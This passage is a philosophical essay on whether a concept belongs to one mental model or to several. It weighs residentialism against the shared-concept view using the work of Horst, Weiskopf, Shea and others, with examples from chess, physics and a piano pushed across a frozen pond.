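# Whether concepts belong to one mental model or to several, and what follows for interpreting representations

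## What concepts and mental models are, and what "residing" means

A concept is a mental representation that a thinker can combine with others to form thoughts. For example, DOG is part of the thought that the dog is asleep (philosophers often write concepts in capitals to distinguish them from words and from the things they represent). A mental model is an internal structure that represents a situation or subject area, such as the layout of a house or the workings of a simple circuit, and that its owner can use to predict, explain or plan. It is an open question whether each concept belongs to one model and owes its identity to its place there, whether one concept can occur in many models, and whether some concepts belong to no model. Researchers who study the internals of artificial neural networks face a version of the same question, because they have to decide when two patterns of activity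 count as one representation.

Someone might wire a small lamp to a battery, work out the household budget, and sort the rubbish in one day, and think about batteries each time. For the wiring, it matters that a battery has two terminals and drives a current round a closed loop. For the budget, it matters that a battery costs a few pounds and runs out. For the rubbish, it matters that a battery contains harmful metals and must stay out of the kitchen bin. Little of what the person knows about batteries for one task helps with the others. Has this person used one concept, BATTERY, three times, or three concepts that share a word?

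### Concepts as representations and as bodies of information

The answer depends partly on what "concept" means, which has long been unclear. Gottlob Frege remarked in 1892 that the word was used sometimes in a psychological sense, sometimes in a logical sense, and sometimes perhaps in a confused mixture of both. Margolis and Laurence (2007) open *The Ontology of Concepts* with this remark and identify two dominant frameworks in contemporary philosophy, one treating concepts as mental representations and the other as abstract objects. The battery question, in the form that matters here, arises only if concepts are mental representations, because an abstract object is not in anyone's head and so cannot be part of a model there.

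People who take concepts to be mental representations use the word "concept" for two things. One is a part of a thought that can be recombined with other parts. Someone who can think that the dog is asleep and that the cat is hungry can also think that the dog is hungry, and the natural explanation is that these thoughts are built from the same few parts. This requirement excludes a lot. For example, English speakers hear "r" and "l" as sounds of different categories, but hearing the difference doesn't require a part that could enter a deliberate thought about "r", so it doesn't require a concept.

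People also call a body of information about a category a concept, such as what batteries typically look like, a few remembered batteries, and some beliefs about why they go flat. In this sense, a person can easily have several concepts for one category. Weiskopf, in *The plurality of concepts*, argues that no single kind of representation can explain all the data that psychologists want concepts to explain, and that context determines which kind a person uses. He is distinguishing kinds of mental structure, so his distinctions don't correspond neatly to lamps, budgets and bins. Rice, in *Concepts as Pluralistic Hybrids*, comes closer to the battery case. He holds that people have several concepts for the same category, that context heavily determines which of them they use, and that each typically links several kinds of information. He could easily say that the battery case involves three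 concepts.

Laurence and Margolis (1999), in *Concepts and Cognitive Science*, propose an arrangement that makes it just as easy to say a person has one concept as several. They treat a concept as an atomic representation, meaning one without internal structure, that is linked to several types of conceptual structure. A person with three sets of information about batteries would then have a single BATTERY concept linked to all three.

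Some of this disagreement is about words. If "concept" means only the recombinable representation, and everything else counts as information about batteries, a person with "three concepts" in Rice's vocabulary might have one. But under either vocabulary, whether the person has one recombinable representation for batteries or three affects how they reason. If the dead battery in the lamp has to be thrown out, a person with one BATTERY concept can go straight from "this is a battery" (known from the wiring) to "this must stay out of the kitchen bin" (known from the sorting). A person with three needs a link between the wiring concept and the sorting concept to make the same inference, and could in principle have both concepts without the link.

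### Types, tokens and individuation

The sentence "a battery is a battery" contains two tokens of the word "battery", two separate patches of ink, and both are tokens of one type. Mental representations also have types and tokens. Each time a thinker uses BATTERY there is a new token, a particular event or state in that thinker's brain, and the type is what such tokens have in common. The person used at least three tokens, since the wiring, the budgeting and the sorting took place at different times. The question "One concept or three?" is about how many types those tokens belong to.

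To decide whether a concept belongs to one mental model or to several, we need an account of what makes a representation the one it is, and so of when two tokens count as the same representation. Philosophers call this individuation. Two tokens can express different concepts even if they share a word or stand for the same thing. The word "bank", for example, is used for both rivers and money. Ancient astronomers could track the morning star and the evening star for years without realising that both were Venus, and to describe their ignorance we have to credit them with two concepts of the same planet.

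The main accounts differ over how much a concept's connections to other concepts matter. Weiskopf (2009), in *Atomism, Pluralism, and Conceptual Content*, describes the atomist answer, which he finds in Jerry Fodor and Ruth Millikan among others. For an atomist, having a concept means having a basic mental symbol with a certain form and a certain reference. The reference depends on a lawful causal connection between things in the world and the symbol, and it makes no difference which other concepts help that connection along. One person may recognise batteries by their terminals, another by the picture on the recycling box, and both may have the same concept. Weiskopf sets this against what he calls localism, which allows a concept's relations to certain other concepts to help make it the concept it is. (At the far end stands holism, for which every connection counts. A holist has to accept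 that anyone who learns a new fact about batteries thereby trades in the old concept for a new one, which is why few people want to be holists.)

What counts as one concept also depends on the level at which we describe the mind. Khalidi (2023), in *Concepts*, surveys work on concepts in neuroscience and psychology and argues that the two fields work at different levels of explanation. If he is right, different brain activity during the wiring and the budgeting would not by itself show that the person used two concepts. Two tokens can differ a good deal as brain events and still belong to one psychological type, much as the same word can be written in pencil or in neon.

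### Temporary and lasting models

The term "mental model" is also ambiguous. The psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested in 1943 that people carry a small-scale model of reality in their heads and try out actions on it before they act. Philip Johnson-Laird later developed the idea into a theory of reasoning. On his theory, a listener who hears that the lamp is to the left of the radio and the radio is to the left of the clock builds an arrangement of the three items. The listener reads off that the lamp is to the left of the clock, then checks whether any other arrangement would fit the description but contradict that conclusion. Such a model represents one situation, and the reasoner can discard it once the problem is solved.

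In *Cognitive Pluralism*, Horst (2016) uses "mental model" for something more durable, an internal surrogate that mirrors features of a whole subject area. He considers such models the fundamental units of understanding. Huebner (2016), in a review also titled *Cognitive Pluralism*, quotes Horst's description of them as "idealized domain-sized units of understanding", each with its own inventory of objects, properties and processes and its own rules of inference. Models in this sense include intuitive theories, which are the everyday understandings of living things, physical objects and other minds that psychologists find in people who have never studied biology, physics or psychology.

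A mental model in either sense need not be a picture. Horst asks his readers to imagine a familiar room and count the electrical outlets, and he expects most of them to explore a model as they do it. Huebner, who says that he lacks rich visual imagery, did not know what to infer from the exercise. Nothing in the definition obliges him to see anything. If he can work out how many outlets there are by using a structure that stands for the room, he has a model of the room, whatever it is like for him to use it. (Logicians have a further sense of "model", an assignment of meanings to the symbols of a formal language, which has no bearing on what is in anyone's head.)

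Concepts can plausibly reside only in lasting models. If BATTERY belonged to the temporary model someone builds of a particular lamp, the concept would disappear with that model, and the person could not reuse it to apply what they had learned about batteries to the next lamp. It is more plausible that BATTERY belongs to a lasting model of simple circuits, and that tokens of it appear in the temporary models a person builds using the lasting one. From here on, "model" means a lasting model unless otherwise stated.

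### Three things "resides" could mean

On its weakest reading, the claim that BATTERY resides in a person's model of simple circuits is about storage. It means that the mind keeps the concept, or most of what it knows about batteries, together with its knowledge of circuits, so that thinking about circuits readily brings batteries to mind. An atomist can accept this, and so can Laurence and Margolis, whose atomic representations come with links to stored structures. We learn little about what makes a concept the concept it is from where a person stores information.

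A stronger claim is that BATTERY is confined to the circuit model, meaning that the person never uses it anywhere else. This could be an accident. Suppose a chess player has only ever used the concept EN PASSANT (a special pawn capture) while thinking about chess, and one day she jokes that a colleague took her promotion en passant. If she used the old concept in the joke, then its earlier confinement to chess was only a habit. We would need a further reason to say that she could not have used the old concept and must have formed a new one.

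The individuation reading supplies such a reason, because it holds that a concept's role in the model makes it the concept it is. If chess players lose a wooden bishop and put a bottle cap on its square, the cap is then a bishop, because it moves as bishops move. While the wooden piece is propping a window open, it does nothing that makes anything a bishop. Similarly, BATTERY would be whatever representation does a certain job in the circuit model: it stands for the part with two terminals that drives the current, and it supports the inference that a gap in the loop will put the lamp out. A representation that did none of this would be a different concept, even if its owner used the word "battery" for it.

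The dispute depends on the individuation reading, because only that reading provides a criterion for whether the lamp concept and the rubbish concept are one concept or two. It also commits its defenders to more than the other readings do. Someone who learns that electrons flow in the opposite direction to the current drawn on circuit diagrams has changed their model. On the storage reading, this is new information stored in the same place. On the individuation reading, the concept survives only if enough of its old role does, so a defender needs a way to distinguish the parts of the role that fix the concept from those a person can freely revise. Otherwise, the problem with holism recurs inside each model.

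### Residentialism and the ways to deny it

Residentialism is the view that each concept belongs to exactly one mental model, and that its role in that model makes it the concept it is. The label is uncommon, and here it means only this view.

Residentialism is a kind of molecularism, the family of views on which only some of a concept's connections fix its identity. For a residentialist, these are the connections within a single model. In the summary of his book, Horst says that his picture favours a "molecularist" semantics, but that alone would not make him a residentialist, since a molecularist can select the connections on some other basis, or can let a concept's role in two models count.

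The view would be trivially true of a mind with a single model of everything, because every concept in that mind would have only one model to belong to. It has content only if people have many models and there is a principled way to tell where one stops and the next begins. Horst's abstract on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, gives a reason to expect many models, because models can be incompatible and it may not be possible to combine them into one consistent "super model". It is harder to find a principled way to draw the boundaries. A residentialist who wants to avoid concluding that a person has three battery concepts could say that the person has one broad model of household goods, covering how they work, what they cost and where they go when they break. The person would then have a single concept BATTERY, but this doesn't support the view if the only reason to merge the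 models is that BATTERY appears in all of them.

Residentialism is a claim about every concept, so a single exception would refute it. The exception could be a concept that belongs to several models or one that belongs to none. BATTERY would be an exception of the first kind if a person uses the same concept for the lamp, the budget and the bin. On the shared-concept view, this can happen, and Nicholas Shea's account of concepts as an interface between separate stores of information is one developed version of that view. Horst discusses the two possibilities in separate sections of his chapter on semantics, "Concepts with Multiple Models" and "Concepts without Models".

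These two failures are independent. A mind could have a model for every concept and still use some concepts in several models. Another mind could keep each subject concept inside one model but have a few other concepts, perhaps including NOT, that belong to none. Evidence that people reuse BATTERY across tasks therefore doesn't show that model-free concepts exist, and finding a model-free concept wouldn't settle whether BATTERY is one concept or three. Residentialism could also be false as a universal claim but close to the truth about most concepts, which would still be useful to know when interpreting a mind.

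The home-model view lies between residentialism and the wider forms of sharing. It keeps residentialism's most distinctive idea, that a concept is what it is because of its role in one particular model, but drops the claim that the concept belongs to that model alone. BATTERY might get its identity from the circuit model and still be used in the budget and rubbish-sorting models, much as a newspaper can use "checkmate" without changing the rules of chess. Since one concept figures in several models, the home-model view is strictly a version of the shared-concept view.

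This version of sharing also predicts an asymmetry that other versions do not. If the circuit model is the home of BATTERY, a person who lost that model, for instance through brain damage, should lose the concept everywhere, and the budget entry for batteries should become just a word with a price beside it. Losing the budget model should leave the concept intact. Experiments would have to test whether any real concept behaves this way, and a defender would first have to say how to identify the home. Suppose a child knows batteries as the things that make a toy talk, and learns about circuits ten years later. Either the child had a different concept for those ten years, or the concept's home has since moved.

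## The case for placing each concept in one model

In the traditional picture of the mind, which Horst wants to replace, people combine word-sized concepts into sentence-sized beliefs and link those beliefs into arguments. His alternative, cognitive pluralism, holds that the basic units of understanding are special-purpose models, each useful for some part of the world. People have many of these models, rather than one integrated model of everything or a long inventory of separate beliefs. If models are more basic than concepts, a concept may seem to get its identity from the model it belongs to.

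### Horst's models and his theory of meaning

Someone who can recite that bishops move diagonally, but can't see what a bishop threatens on a board, has some beliefs about chess but not much understanding of it. Horst observes that chess players often see the pieces as able to move in particular ways, and see positions as opportunities for particular plans. He argues that they must perceive the board through a template for the whole game.

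Huebner's review lists four kinds of evidence that Horst offers for the general claim. Infants track objects, estimate quantities and recognise agents using separate systems that appear early in life. Older children and adults have intuitive theories, each with its own assumptions. Other animals rely largely on bundles of specialised abilities, and human minds evolved from minds of that kind. AI researchers have had success with frames, which are data structures listing the objects and events to expect in a stereotyped situation. Huebner finds the claim plausible but doubts that it overturns the traditional picture, which already includes modules, self-contained processors that pass their results to a general reasoning system. Many researchers treat the infant systems as modules of this kind. Pesonen, in a preprint on mental models and representation, reports wider support for Horst's broader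 point, with a growing number of cognitive scientists considering mental models key to understanding higher cognition.

Even if he is right about understanding, it doesn't follow that each concept belongs to one model. Only a team can win or lose a football match, but a player can still play for both a club and a national team.

Horst's remarks on meaning come closer to residentialism. He writes of "tight connections between concepts and inference patterns within the domain", and of much looser connections between domains. A molecularist could say that only the tight connections fix a concept's identity, which would be very close to residentialism. But Horst doesn't take this step in the summary on his website, where he says that rival theories of meaning can be complementary, each an idealized model of a different dimension of evaluation. His chapter on semantics includes a section called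 "The Multiple Lives of Concepts" and works towards what he calls a "schematic multifactor account". These phrases suggest he doesn't think that a single role in a single model makes a concept what it is, though headings can't show how he treats the difficult cases.

In the abstract on PhilPeople, Horst says that incompatible models can lead to inconsistent beliefs, which is a further hint that he allows models to share concepts. Suppose one model supports the belief that light is a wave and another the belief that light is not a wave. If each model had its own concept of light, the two beliefs would be no more inconsistent, from the thinker's point of view, than an ancient astronomer's belief that the morning star had risen and the evening star had not. The beliefs contradict each other in the thinker's own terms only if both contain the same concept. So Horst is a molecularist who, on this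 evidence, qualifies the claim that a concept belongs to one model. These passages don't commit him to residentialism, so the arguments for it have to come mostly from elsewhere.

### Definitions that go round in a circle

It is hard to explain what a chess bishop is without explaining a good deal of chess. This suggests the following argument:

1. To have the concept BISHOP, a person must grasp how a bishop moves and captures.
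2. Nobody can grasp this without other chess concepts, such as MOVE and CAPTURE, and the rules that connect them.
3. What a person must grasp in order to have a concept makes it the concept it is.
4. So BISHOP is the concept it is because of its place in a model of chess.

Newtonian MASS seems to work the same way. According to Newton's second law, F = ma, the force on a body equals its mass times its acceleration. People explain mass as a body's resistance to acceleration by a force, and force as whatever accelerates a mass. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn argued that students have to learn "mass" and "force" together, along with the law, because neither term can be usefully defined without the other.

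The philosopher David Lewis, building on work by Frank Ramsey, showed how to remove the apparent circularity from these definitions. First we write all the rules of chess as one sentence, T(bishop, rook, king, ...). Then we replace each chess term with a variable to get "there are kinds of thing x, y, z, ... such that T(x, y, z, ...)". A bishop is whatever fills the x position. The new sentence contains no chess terms, so we can define all of them together without using any of them in the definition.

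This method helps the residentialist by making precise how a term's role in a whole body of rules could define it. But it works only if the remaining words, including "diagonal" and "board", already have meanings. A child can learn the concept DIAGONAL by drawing lines across a square and then use it to understand how bishops move. Unless the child forms a second DIAGONAL for chess, the chess model contains a concept whose identity does not depend on chess.

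The physics example has a similar complication. MASS and FORCE may depend on each other, but ACCELERATION can be defined without either, as the rate at which velocity changes. Galileo studied the acceleration of falling bodies decades before Newton published his second law. If Newton's readers used the concept they already had, then ACCELERATION came from outside what is the textbook example of a closed circle of concepts.

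An atomist would reject premise 3, arguing that the knowledge a person needs to acquire a concept may not be part of the concept. Even if premise 3 is true, the argument covers only the concepts that a model introduces, and most models also use concepts that people already have.

### Concepts that change together

The developmental psychologist Susan Carey has argued that learners sometimes replace a whole group of concepts rather than just adding facts to the ones they have. She and Marianne Wiser studied the writings of the Accademia del Cimento, a group of seventeenth-century experimenters in Florence, and concluded that the group had a single concept that combined features of heat and temperature.

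Pouring two identical cups of warm water into a jug shows why heat and temperature need separate concepts. The water in the jug holds twice as much heat as either cup did, but its temperature is the same. Weight and density differ in the same way, since pressing two identical lumps of clay together makes a lump with twice the weight and the same density. Someone with one concept for both quantities in either pair will be inclined to say both that the quantity has increased and that it hasn't.

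Carey and her colleagues found signs of such a concept in children. Many young schoolchildren say that a tiny crumb of polystyrene weighs nothing at all. An adult knows that the weight of a block is the sum of the weights of its crumbs, so if every crumb weighed nothing, the block would weigh nothing too. The children don't seem to be thinking about density either, since the crumb is as dense as the block. On Carey's reading, their concept is neither the adult WEIGHT nor the adult DENSITY, and they acquire both adult concepts while also revising their ideas about matter. (She thinks learners get there with the help of placeholder symbols, which they learn before they can give them much content.)

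A residentialist can use these findings as follows:

1. Learners come to separate HEAT from TEMPERATURE, and WEIGHT from DENSITY, as part of a change in a larger theory.
2. The concept they had beforehand matches neither of the concepts they end up with.
3. The best explanation is that each of the new concepts owes its identity to its connections with others in the new theory.
4. So each of them is the concept it is because of its place in that theory.

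Learning two concepts at the same time would be poor evidence by itself that one depends on the other. Children may learn KNIFE and FORK at the same meals, but nobody concludes that KNIFE is partly defined by FORK. The argument rests mostly on premise 2, which is open to challenge. A child who says that the crumb weighs nothing may mean only that it feels like nothing in the hand. Adults think about weight in this way too, for example when deciding which shopping bag to carry. If so, the child might have an ordinary concept of felt weight, which the adult keeps while adding another for physics.

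The historical case is stronger, because the Florentine experimenters had thermometers and were trying to measure what they were talking about. But heat and temperature are theoretical quantities that scientists took a long time to distinguish. A finding about them is weak evidence about SPOON, a concept few people acquire by replacing one theory with another.

### The Pope as a bachelor

Many textbooks define a bachelor as an unmarried adult man. The Pope fits this definition, but it is odd to call him a bachelor. In *Women, Fire, and Dangerous Things* (1987), the linguist George Lakoff explained this with an idealized cognitive model, his term for a simplified picture of some part of life. The model behind "bachelor" is of a society in which people marry, usually to one partner, at around a certain age. It leaves out priests who have promised never to marry. Lakoff, who took much of this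 explanation from his fellow linguist Charles Fillmore, held that the textbook definition is correct within the model, and that the word sounds odder the more the real situation differs from it.

As an argument for residentialism, the explanation runs:

1. The Pope meets the textbook definition of a bachelor, but calling him one is odd.
2. It is odd because his situation doesn't fit the simplified model of marriage that people use when they think about bachelors.
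3. A poor fit with the model would not have this effect if BACHELOR were independent of it.
4. So BACHELOR is the concept it is because of its place in the model of marriage.

The weak point is premise 3. "The Pope is a bachelor" could be true but misleading, because people who call a man a bachelor usually want to suggest that he might marry or that he lives in a certain way. If the Pope had to tick "married", "widowed" or "bachelor" on a form, he would have no trouble choosing, which would be hard to explain if the concept didn't apply to him. The model might influence when people find the word appropriate without helping to make BACHELOR the concept it is.

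Lakoff's own treatment of MOTHER is also awkward for a residentialist because, even if BACHELOR has one model, MOTHER seems to have five. In these models, a mother is the woman who gives birth to the child, contributes the egg, raises the child, is married to the father, or is the child's closest female ancestor. The same woman usually fits all five. When she doesn't, as with adoption or egg donation, people may disagree about who the real mother is, and no single model settles the question.

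### Theories made of concepts, and concepts as theories

The best-known psychological version of this general idea comes from Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin's 1985 paper, "The Role of Theories in Conceptual Coherence". They asked why some collections of things make sensible categories and others don't. Similarity, the usual answer, isn't enough, because any two things share endless properties. Plums and lawnmowers, for example, both weigh less than a tonne, less than two tonnes, and so on. Murphy and Medin proposed that people's background theories determine which properties matter.

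One of their examples was a party guest who jumps into a swimming pool fully clothed. People may well conclude that he is drunk, because drunkenness would explain what he did, even though hardly anyone has "jumps into pools in clothes" on a mental list of the features of drunk people. The entry on concepts in the *Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science* gives a simpler case. People know that someone with flu has a virus and a runny nose, and that the virus causes the runny nose, so their knowledge of flu is more than a list of features.

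Psychologists call this approach the theory-theory of concepts, a name that covers two claims. The first is that concepts are parts of theories, as VIRUS is part of a theory of disease. The second is that each concept is itself a small theory, so that FLU is everything a person believes about the causes and effects of flu. Only the first claim supports residentialism, because it places each concept within a larger structure. If FLU were itself a theory, it would be its own model, and saying that it belonged to one model would be uninformative.

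Treating concepts as theories also creates a regress. A theory of flu consists of beliefs, and those beliefs contain concepts such as VIRUS and CAUSE. If these concepts are also theories, they contain further concepts, and so on. Either some concepts are not theories, or the explanation is circular.

Murphy and Medin's evidence also isn't enough to establish residentialism. A theory might explain why a category's members belong together, or help someone decide what to include in it, without making the concept what it is. A detective's theory of a burglary helps her decide who the burglar was, but she had the concept BURGLAR before she had the theory.

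### The threat of holism

On all of these arguments, some of a concept's connections help determine its identity, so the residentialist has to say which ones. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore argued in *Holism* (1992) that this is hard to do. Weiskopf calls the objection the principled basis argument and sets it out as follows. If a concept's connections to other concepts determine its identity, then either only some of them do or all of them do. There is no principled way to select only some, so all of them do, and the result is holism.

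W. V. Quine argued against the distinction between truths that hold by definition and truths that depend on how the world is. His argument supports the claim that there is no principled way to select only some of a concept's connections as part of its meaning. If there is no such distinction, we can't say that "bishops move diagonally" belongs to the meaning of "bishop" while "bishops are worth about three pawns" is just something players believe.

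Holism would make ordinary disagreement very hard to describe. Suppose Ann thinks that bishops are usually better than knights, and Ben thinks the reverse. If all of a concept's connections determine its identity, Ann and Ben have different concepts of a bishop, so Ben is not denying what Ann believes. And when Ann's BISHOP changes, every concept connected to it changes too, as does every concept connected to those, so a psychologist could never say that two people share a concept.

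A residentialist can say that only knowledge inside a concept's model helps determine which concept it is. This is a partial answer, since news about a cathedral's bishop then leaves the chess concept BISHOP unchanged. But a new opening is knowledge about chess, so if everything in the chess model counts, the player's BISHOP becomes a different concept with every chess lesson.

### Weiskopf's localist reply

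Weiskopf answers Fodor and Lepore by using psychology to distinguish the features that determine a concept's identity from its owner's other beliefs. Many well-supported psychological accounts treat concepts as complex representations made up of features. He argues that part of this complexity can plausibly be read as meaning, because the features themselves represent properties. When an account explains a range of behaviour, we should take it as a provisional guide to the mental structures that produce that behaviour. So we have provisional reason to think that a concept's identity depends on a limited set of features rather than on everything its owner believes.

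Weiskopf supports the first of these steps with several research traditions. In prototype accounts, a concept holds information about what members of a category are usually like. In causal accounts, it also represents which properties cause which, so someone's concept of a cat might include the information that feeding a cat makes it happy and that happiness makes it purr. Some accounts add an essence, a hidden property that people take to cause the visible ones. He follows the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou in describing such structures as frames. A frame contains attributes with values, such as SHAPE: ROUND, and links between them. The frame for WHEEL might contain ROUND, CAN ROLL and a link indicating that being round helps the wheel roll. These structures are small, which matters for the holism objection. A person may know hundreds of facts about cats that are not in the frame they use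 to recognise one.

The objector can ask why the frame includes one feature and not another. Weiskopf replies that this depends on how the mind acquires, retrieves and modifies its representations. People may include a feature because they often use it in reasoning about the category, because it suits their present goals, or because it was useful before. He sees no need for a deeper answer.

Weiskopf also answers the objection that complex structures of this kind can't be concepts because they don't combine properly. For example, people expect a pet fish to live in a bowl, though they don't expect this of pets or fish in general. He follows Jesse Prinz and Philip Robbins in arguing that concepts need only be able to combine without such added expectations, even if people usually add some.

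The chess example supports the distinction between changing a concept and using it in a larger representation. Suppose a player's BISHOP frame contains the information that the piece moves diagonally over any number of empty squares, linked to the fact that it stays on one colour. The player then learns the Catalan Opening, in which White puts a bishop on g2 to control a long diagonal, and so gains a new plan that includes BISHOP. On Weiskopf's account, being part of a larger representation doesn't alter a concept, just as CATS doesn't change when it enters the thought that cats chase mice. The account therefore correctly implies that the lesson leaves BISHOP unchanged.

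The answer is less clear after the player has used the Catalan in several hundred games. By then the usefulness of a bishop on g2 may come up constantly when the player reasons about bishops, and Weiskopf gives frequent use as one reason for a feature to enter a frame. The rule that a pawn reaching the last row can become a bishop may stay out, because players nearly always choose a queen. So under his distinction, the concept would sometimes include strategy but exclude a rule of the game.

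Weiskopf can soften this result because he gives each concept two kinds of content. Its referential content is the category it stands for, and its cognitive content is the set of properties under which the thinker represents that category. Someone whose CAT includes HAS A TAIL can correctly recognise a tailless cat as a cat while misrepresenting it as having a tail. In the same way, the Catalan player's BISHOP could gain new cognitive content and still refer to the same pieces. Ann and Ben can also disagree about bishops, because both are talking about bishops however differently they represent them. This is a good answer to the worry that nobody shares any concepts, but whether the player still has the same concept now depends on which kind of content we ask about.

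In chess, the rule book separates acquiring a new concept from learning more about an old one more sharply than psychology does. Until the late fifteenth century, the piece that became the modern bishop jumped exactly two squares diagonally. A residentialist can say that players who adopted the modern move acquired a new concept, while players who learn a new opening keep the one they had. Rule books are rare outside games, and definitions may not be a good substitute. Physicists once treated ½mv² as almost a definition of kinetic energy. In Einstein's theory the formula is (γ − 1)mc², where c is the speed of light and γ is a number that grows with the body's speed, and the old formula is only a good approximation at low speeds. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that physicists had changed their minds about kinetic energy rather than started discussing something else. If he is right, even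 a connection that looks like a definition may not fix the concept.

Ingo Brigandt accepts some holism, and in *Holism, Concept Individuation, and Conceptual Change* he argues that the content of the same scientific term should be individuated differently for different philosophical and explanatory interests. A historian studying how geneticists could disagree might credit them with one concept of a gene, while a historian studying how their explanations changed might count several. This is sensible advice for historians, but a residentialist can't easily take it, because whether a concept belonged to exactly one model would then depend partly on the interests of the person studying it.

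Weiskopf's reply raises a different problem for the residentialist. It blocks holism by making a concept's identity depend only on what the concept refers to and what it contains. Relations to concepts outside it don't count, because counting them would let holism back in. But a concept's role in a surrounding model consists of such relations. Weiskopf concludes that structured concepts are portable, meaning that a person can use them in different belief systems and patterns of inference without changing their identity. A localist BISHOP would keep its few features in any model, so it need not stay in the chess model. The residentialist can borrow Weiskopf's idea that psychology might determine what counts toward a concept's identity, but would have to include connections in the model that he leaves out.

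### Depending on a model and depending on only one

Even if a residentialist finds a satisfactory line, and the arguments from interdefinition, conceptual change and misfit all succeed for the concepts they discuss, it follows only that each of those concepts depends on some model. This is an important result against the view that a concept's connections never matter, but it leaves open how many models each concept depends on. MOTHER might depend on several models jointly, so that a person who lacked any one of them would have a different concept. Or it might need only one of several, so that a person could lack any particular one and still have the concept.

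The problem arises even in chess. In Chess960, a variant, players shuffle the pieces on the back row before the game, but the bishops move as usual. Someone who plays both Chess960 and standard chess needs different opening knowledge for each, and may well have two models. BISHOP plays almost the same role in both, so the argument from interdefinition gives no reason to place it in only one. The residentialist could say that a single model covers both games, but would need a reason other than the shared pieces.

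With MASS, more depends on the choice. Newton's second law uses the mass that resists acceleration, which we can write as mᵢ. His law of gravitation uses the mass on which gravity acts, m_g. A body at distance r from the centre of the Earth, whose mass is M, feels a force GMm_g/r², where G is a constant. Setting this equal to mᵢa gives

a = (m_g/mᵢ) × GM/r².

A student with one concept of mass automatically cancels gravitational mass against inertial mass and concludes that all bodies fall at the same rate in a vacuum, while a student with two concepts needs evidence that the ratio of the two is the same for every body. Newton saw the need for this evidence and made pendulums with equal weights of gold, wood, salt and other materials. He found that they swung together to within about one part in a thousand.

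MASS depends on Newtonian theory in both laws. To show that it belongs to only one model, a residentialist must either give an independent reason to count motion and gravitation as one model, or argue that the student who cancels the fraction has been using two concepts.

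## The case for one concept in several models

The main argument for the shared-concept view is that people use what they know about one subject to settle questions about another, which makes sense only if they use the same concept for both. For example, a student who cancels gravitational mass against inertial mass takes a quantity from one law and uses it in another without asking whether both laws concern the same thing. People do this with ordinary concepts too. To assess the argument, we need some idea of how one concept could be part of several models.

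### A concept with two plugs

Shea (2024), in *Concepts at the Interface*, describes such a mechanism. He starts from informational models, which he defines as any collection of connected representations that a thinker can use to work out something new about what is true or what to do. This deliberately loose definition covers a stock of beliefs about Paris, a mental map of a town, an understanding of how the levers on a toy work, and the motor system's running predictions of where a moving hand will end up. It includes the lasting models discussed so far and many simpler structures.

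Many informational models are special-purpose, in that their parts combine only in certain ways. A mental map can represent that the library is north of the pub, but not that the library pays less rent. Concepts combine much more freely in thought, since anyone with the concepts LIBRARY and RENT can put them together. How, then, can thoughts use information stored in models whose parts combine so differently?

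*Concepts as plug & play devices* (Shea, 2022) draws on how rats plan routes. A place cell is a neuron in the hippocampus that fires when the animal is at a particular spot. As a rat explores, cells for neighbouring spots come to activate one another, until their connections mirror the layout of the place. In Shea's simplified account, the brain plans a route by briefly disconnecting these cells from the senses and from movement. It runs through different sequences of cells, picks the shortest route and reconnects the cells, and the rat sets off. The rat can thus use what it learned by exploring to plan while standing still.

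Shea thinks that concepts let people do this deliberately, and with nearly all their special-purpose systems. He takes the recombinable representation to be a temporary label in working memory, which holds the few things someone is thinking about at the moment. The label connects to a store of information that includes beliefs, looks, sounds, movements and feelings. He calls a concept a plug-and-play device with plugs at both ends. At one end, the label combines with other labels to make a thought. At the other, it activates representations in special-purpose systems and keeps them active while those systems process them.

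His example is a shopper who wonders whether a chair will fit in the car. The thought contains CHAIR and CAR, which call up the sizes and shapes of both. The shopper imagines turning the chair round and finds that it probably won't go in, then imagines putting it in legs first with the back seat down and finds that it fits. The result, IT FITS, is again a thought, so the shopper can reason from it in the ordinary way and decide to buy the chair.

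Imagining an action provides information that reasoning alone might miss. Shea cites an experiment by Schwartz and Black, who asked people how far they could tip various glasses before the water spilled. People who only reasoned about the problem usually got it wrong, while people who imagined tipping the glass got it right. They had learned about pouring from practice, but couldn't simply recall what they had learned as a belief.

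### A borrowed piano and a frozen pond

Fitting a chair into a car takes mostly one kind of knowledge. Suppose instead that Nora has borrowed a piano on wheels from her neighbour Marta for a party in a hall across a frozen pond. Should she and a friend push the piano across the ice?

On Shea's account, her deliberation begins with a thought such as WE PUSH THE PIANO ACROSS THE ICE. The labels in this thought give her access to at least three models.

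The first is a model of weight and support, where PIANO enters as a load. The piano weighs 250 kilograms and the two women weigh 150 between them, making 400. A cautious version of an engineers' rule for clear ice gives the safe load in kilograms as 3.5 times the square of the thickness in centimetres. This morning the ice is 11 centimetres thick, and 3.5 × 11² is about 424, so it should hold, with 24 kilograms to spare. (Someone who had never heard of the rule might just imagine the first few steps and listen for a creak.)

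The ice won't stay 11 centimetres thick, so Nora needs a model of melting to predict its thickness. PIANO hardly matters in this model, because the ice will thin with or without a piano. It matters only as a large dark object that would absorb sunlight if the two of them left it standing while they rested. If a mild day melts two centimetres of ice, the safe load by late afternoon will be 3.5 × 9², or about 284 kilograms, which is far too little.

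The model of ownership includes PIANO as something that belongs to Marta, costs a lot to replace and has to go back undamaged. Neither its weight nor the sun is relevant in this model.

These results combine in different ways. The melting model supplies the ice thickness that the support model needs, and from the two together Nora can conclude that she could cross in the morning but not in the afternoon. The ownership model affects how large a margin she should want, without changing either figure, because 24 kilograms is a thin margin when the piano is somebody else's. She might have risked crossing at dawn with an old piano of her own, but since this one is Marta's, she takes the road. Afterwards she can store the result as a conditional belief, IF THE PIANO IS BORROWED, IT STAYS OFF THE ICE, so that she won't have to work it out again next winter.

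Shea's account is better at explaining how one concept can reach several models than how the mind combines the results into the right scenario. When Nora imagines a piano on the ice, PIANO has to call up wheels and weight rather than sonatas. Shea suggests that each concept narrows what the others contribute, as GREEN brings to mind one range of shades in GREEN LEAF and another in GREEN SEA. But the order of the thought matters too, since the same concepts could also describe ice on a piano. Shea's own example is MAN BITES DOG. He tentatively proposes that a concept's role in the thought limits which of its stored information is available, so that MAN brings in only men who are doing something.

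PIANO also relates to the models in more than one way. Nora's knowledge of ownership probably consists largely of beliefs, and PIANO is part of those beliefs. But when she uses her feel for weight to imagine leaning on the piano, PIANO activates a representation of how hard it will be to move. That representation isn't a concept, because it couldn't be part of the thought that the piano is Marta's. So if we say that one concept occurs in all three models, we have to mean that each model either contains the concept or is directly connected to it.

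### Trading on identity

Nora's deliberation suggests an argument:

1. People often reach a single conclusion by drawing on several models.
2. They often do this without a separate premise that the models concern the same thing.
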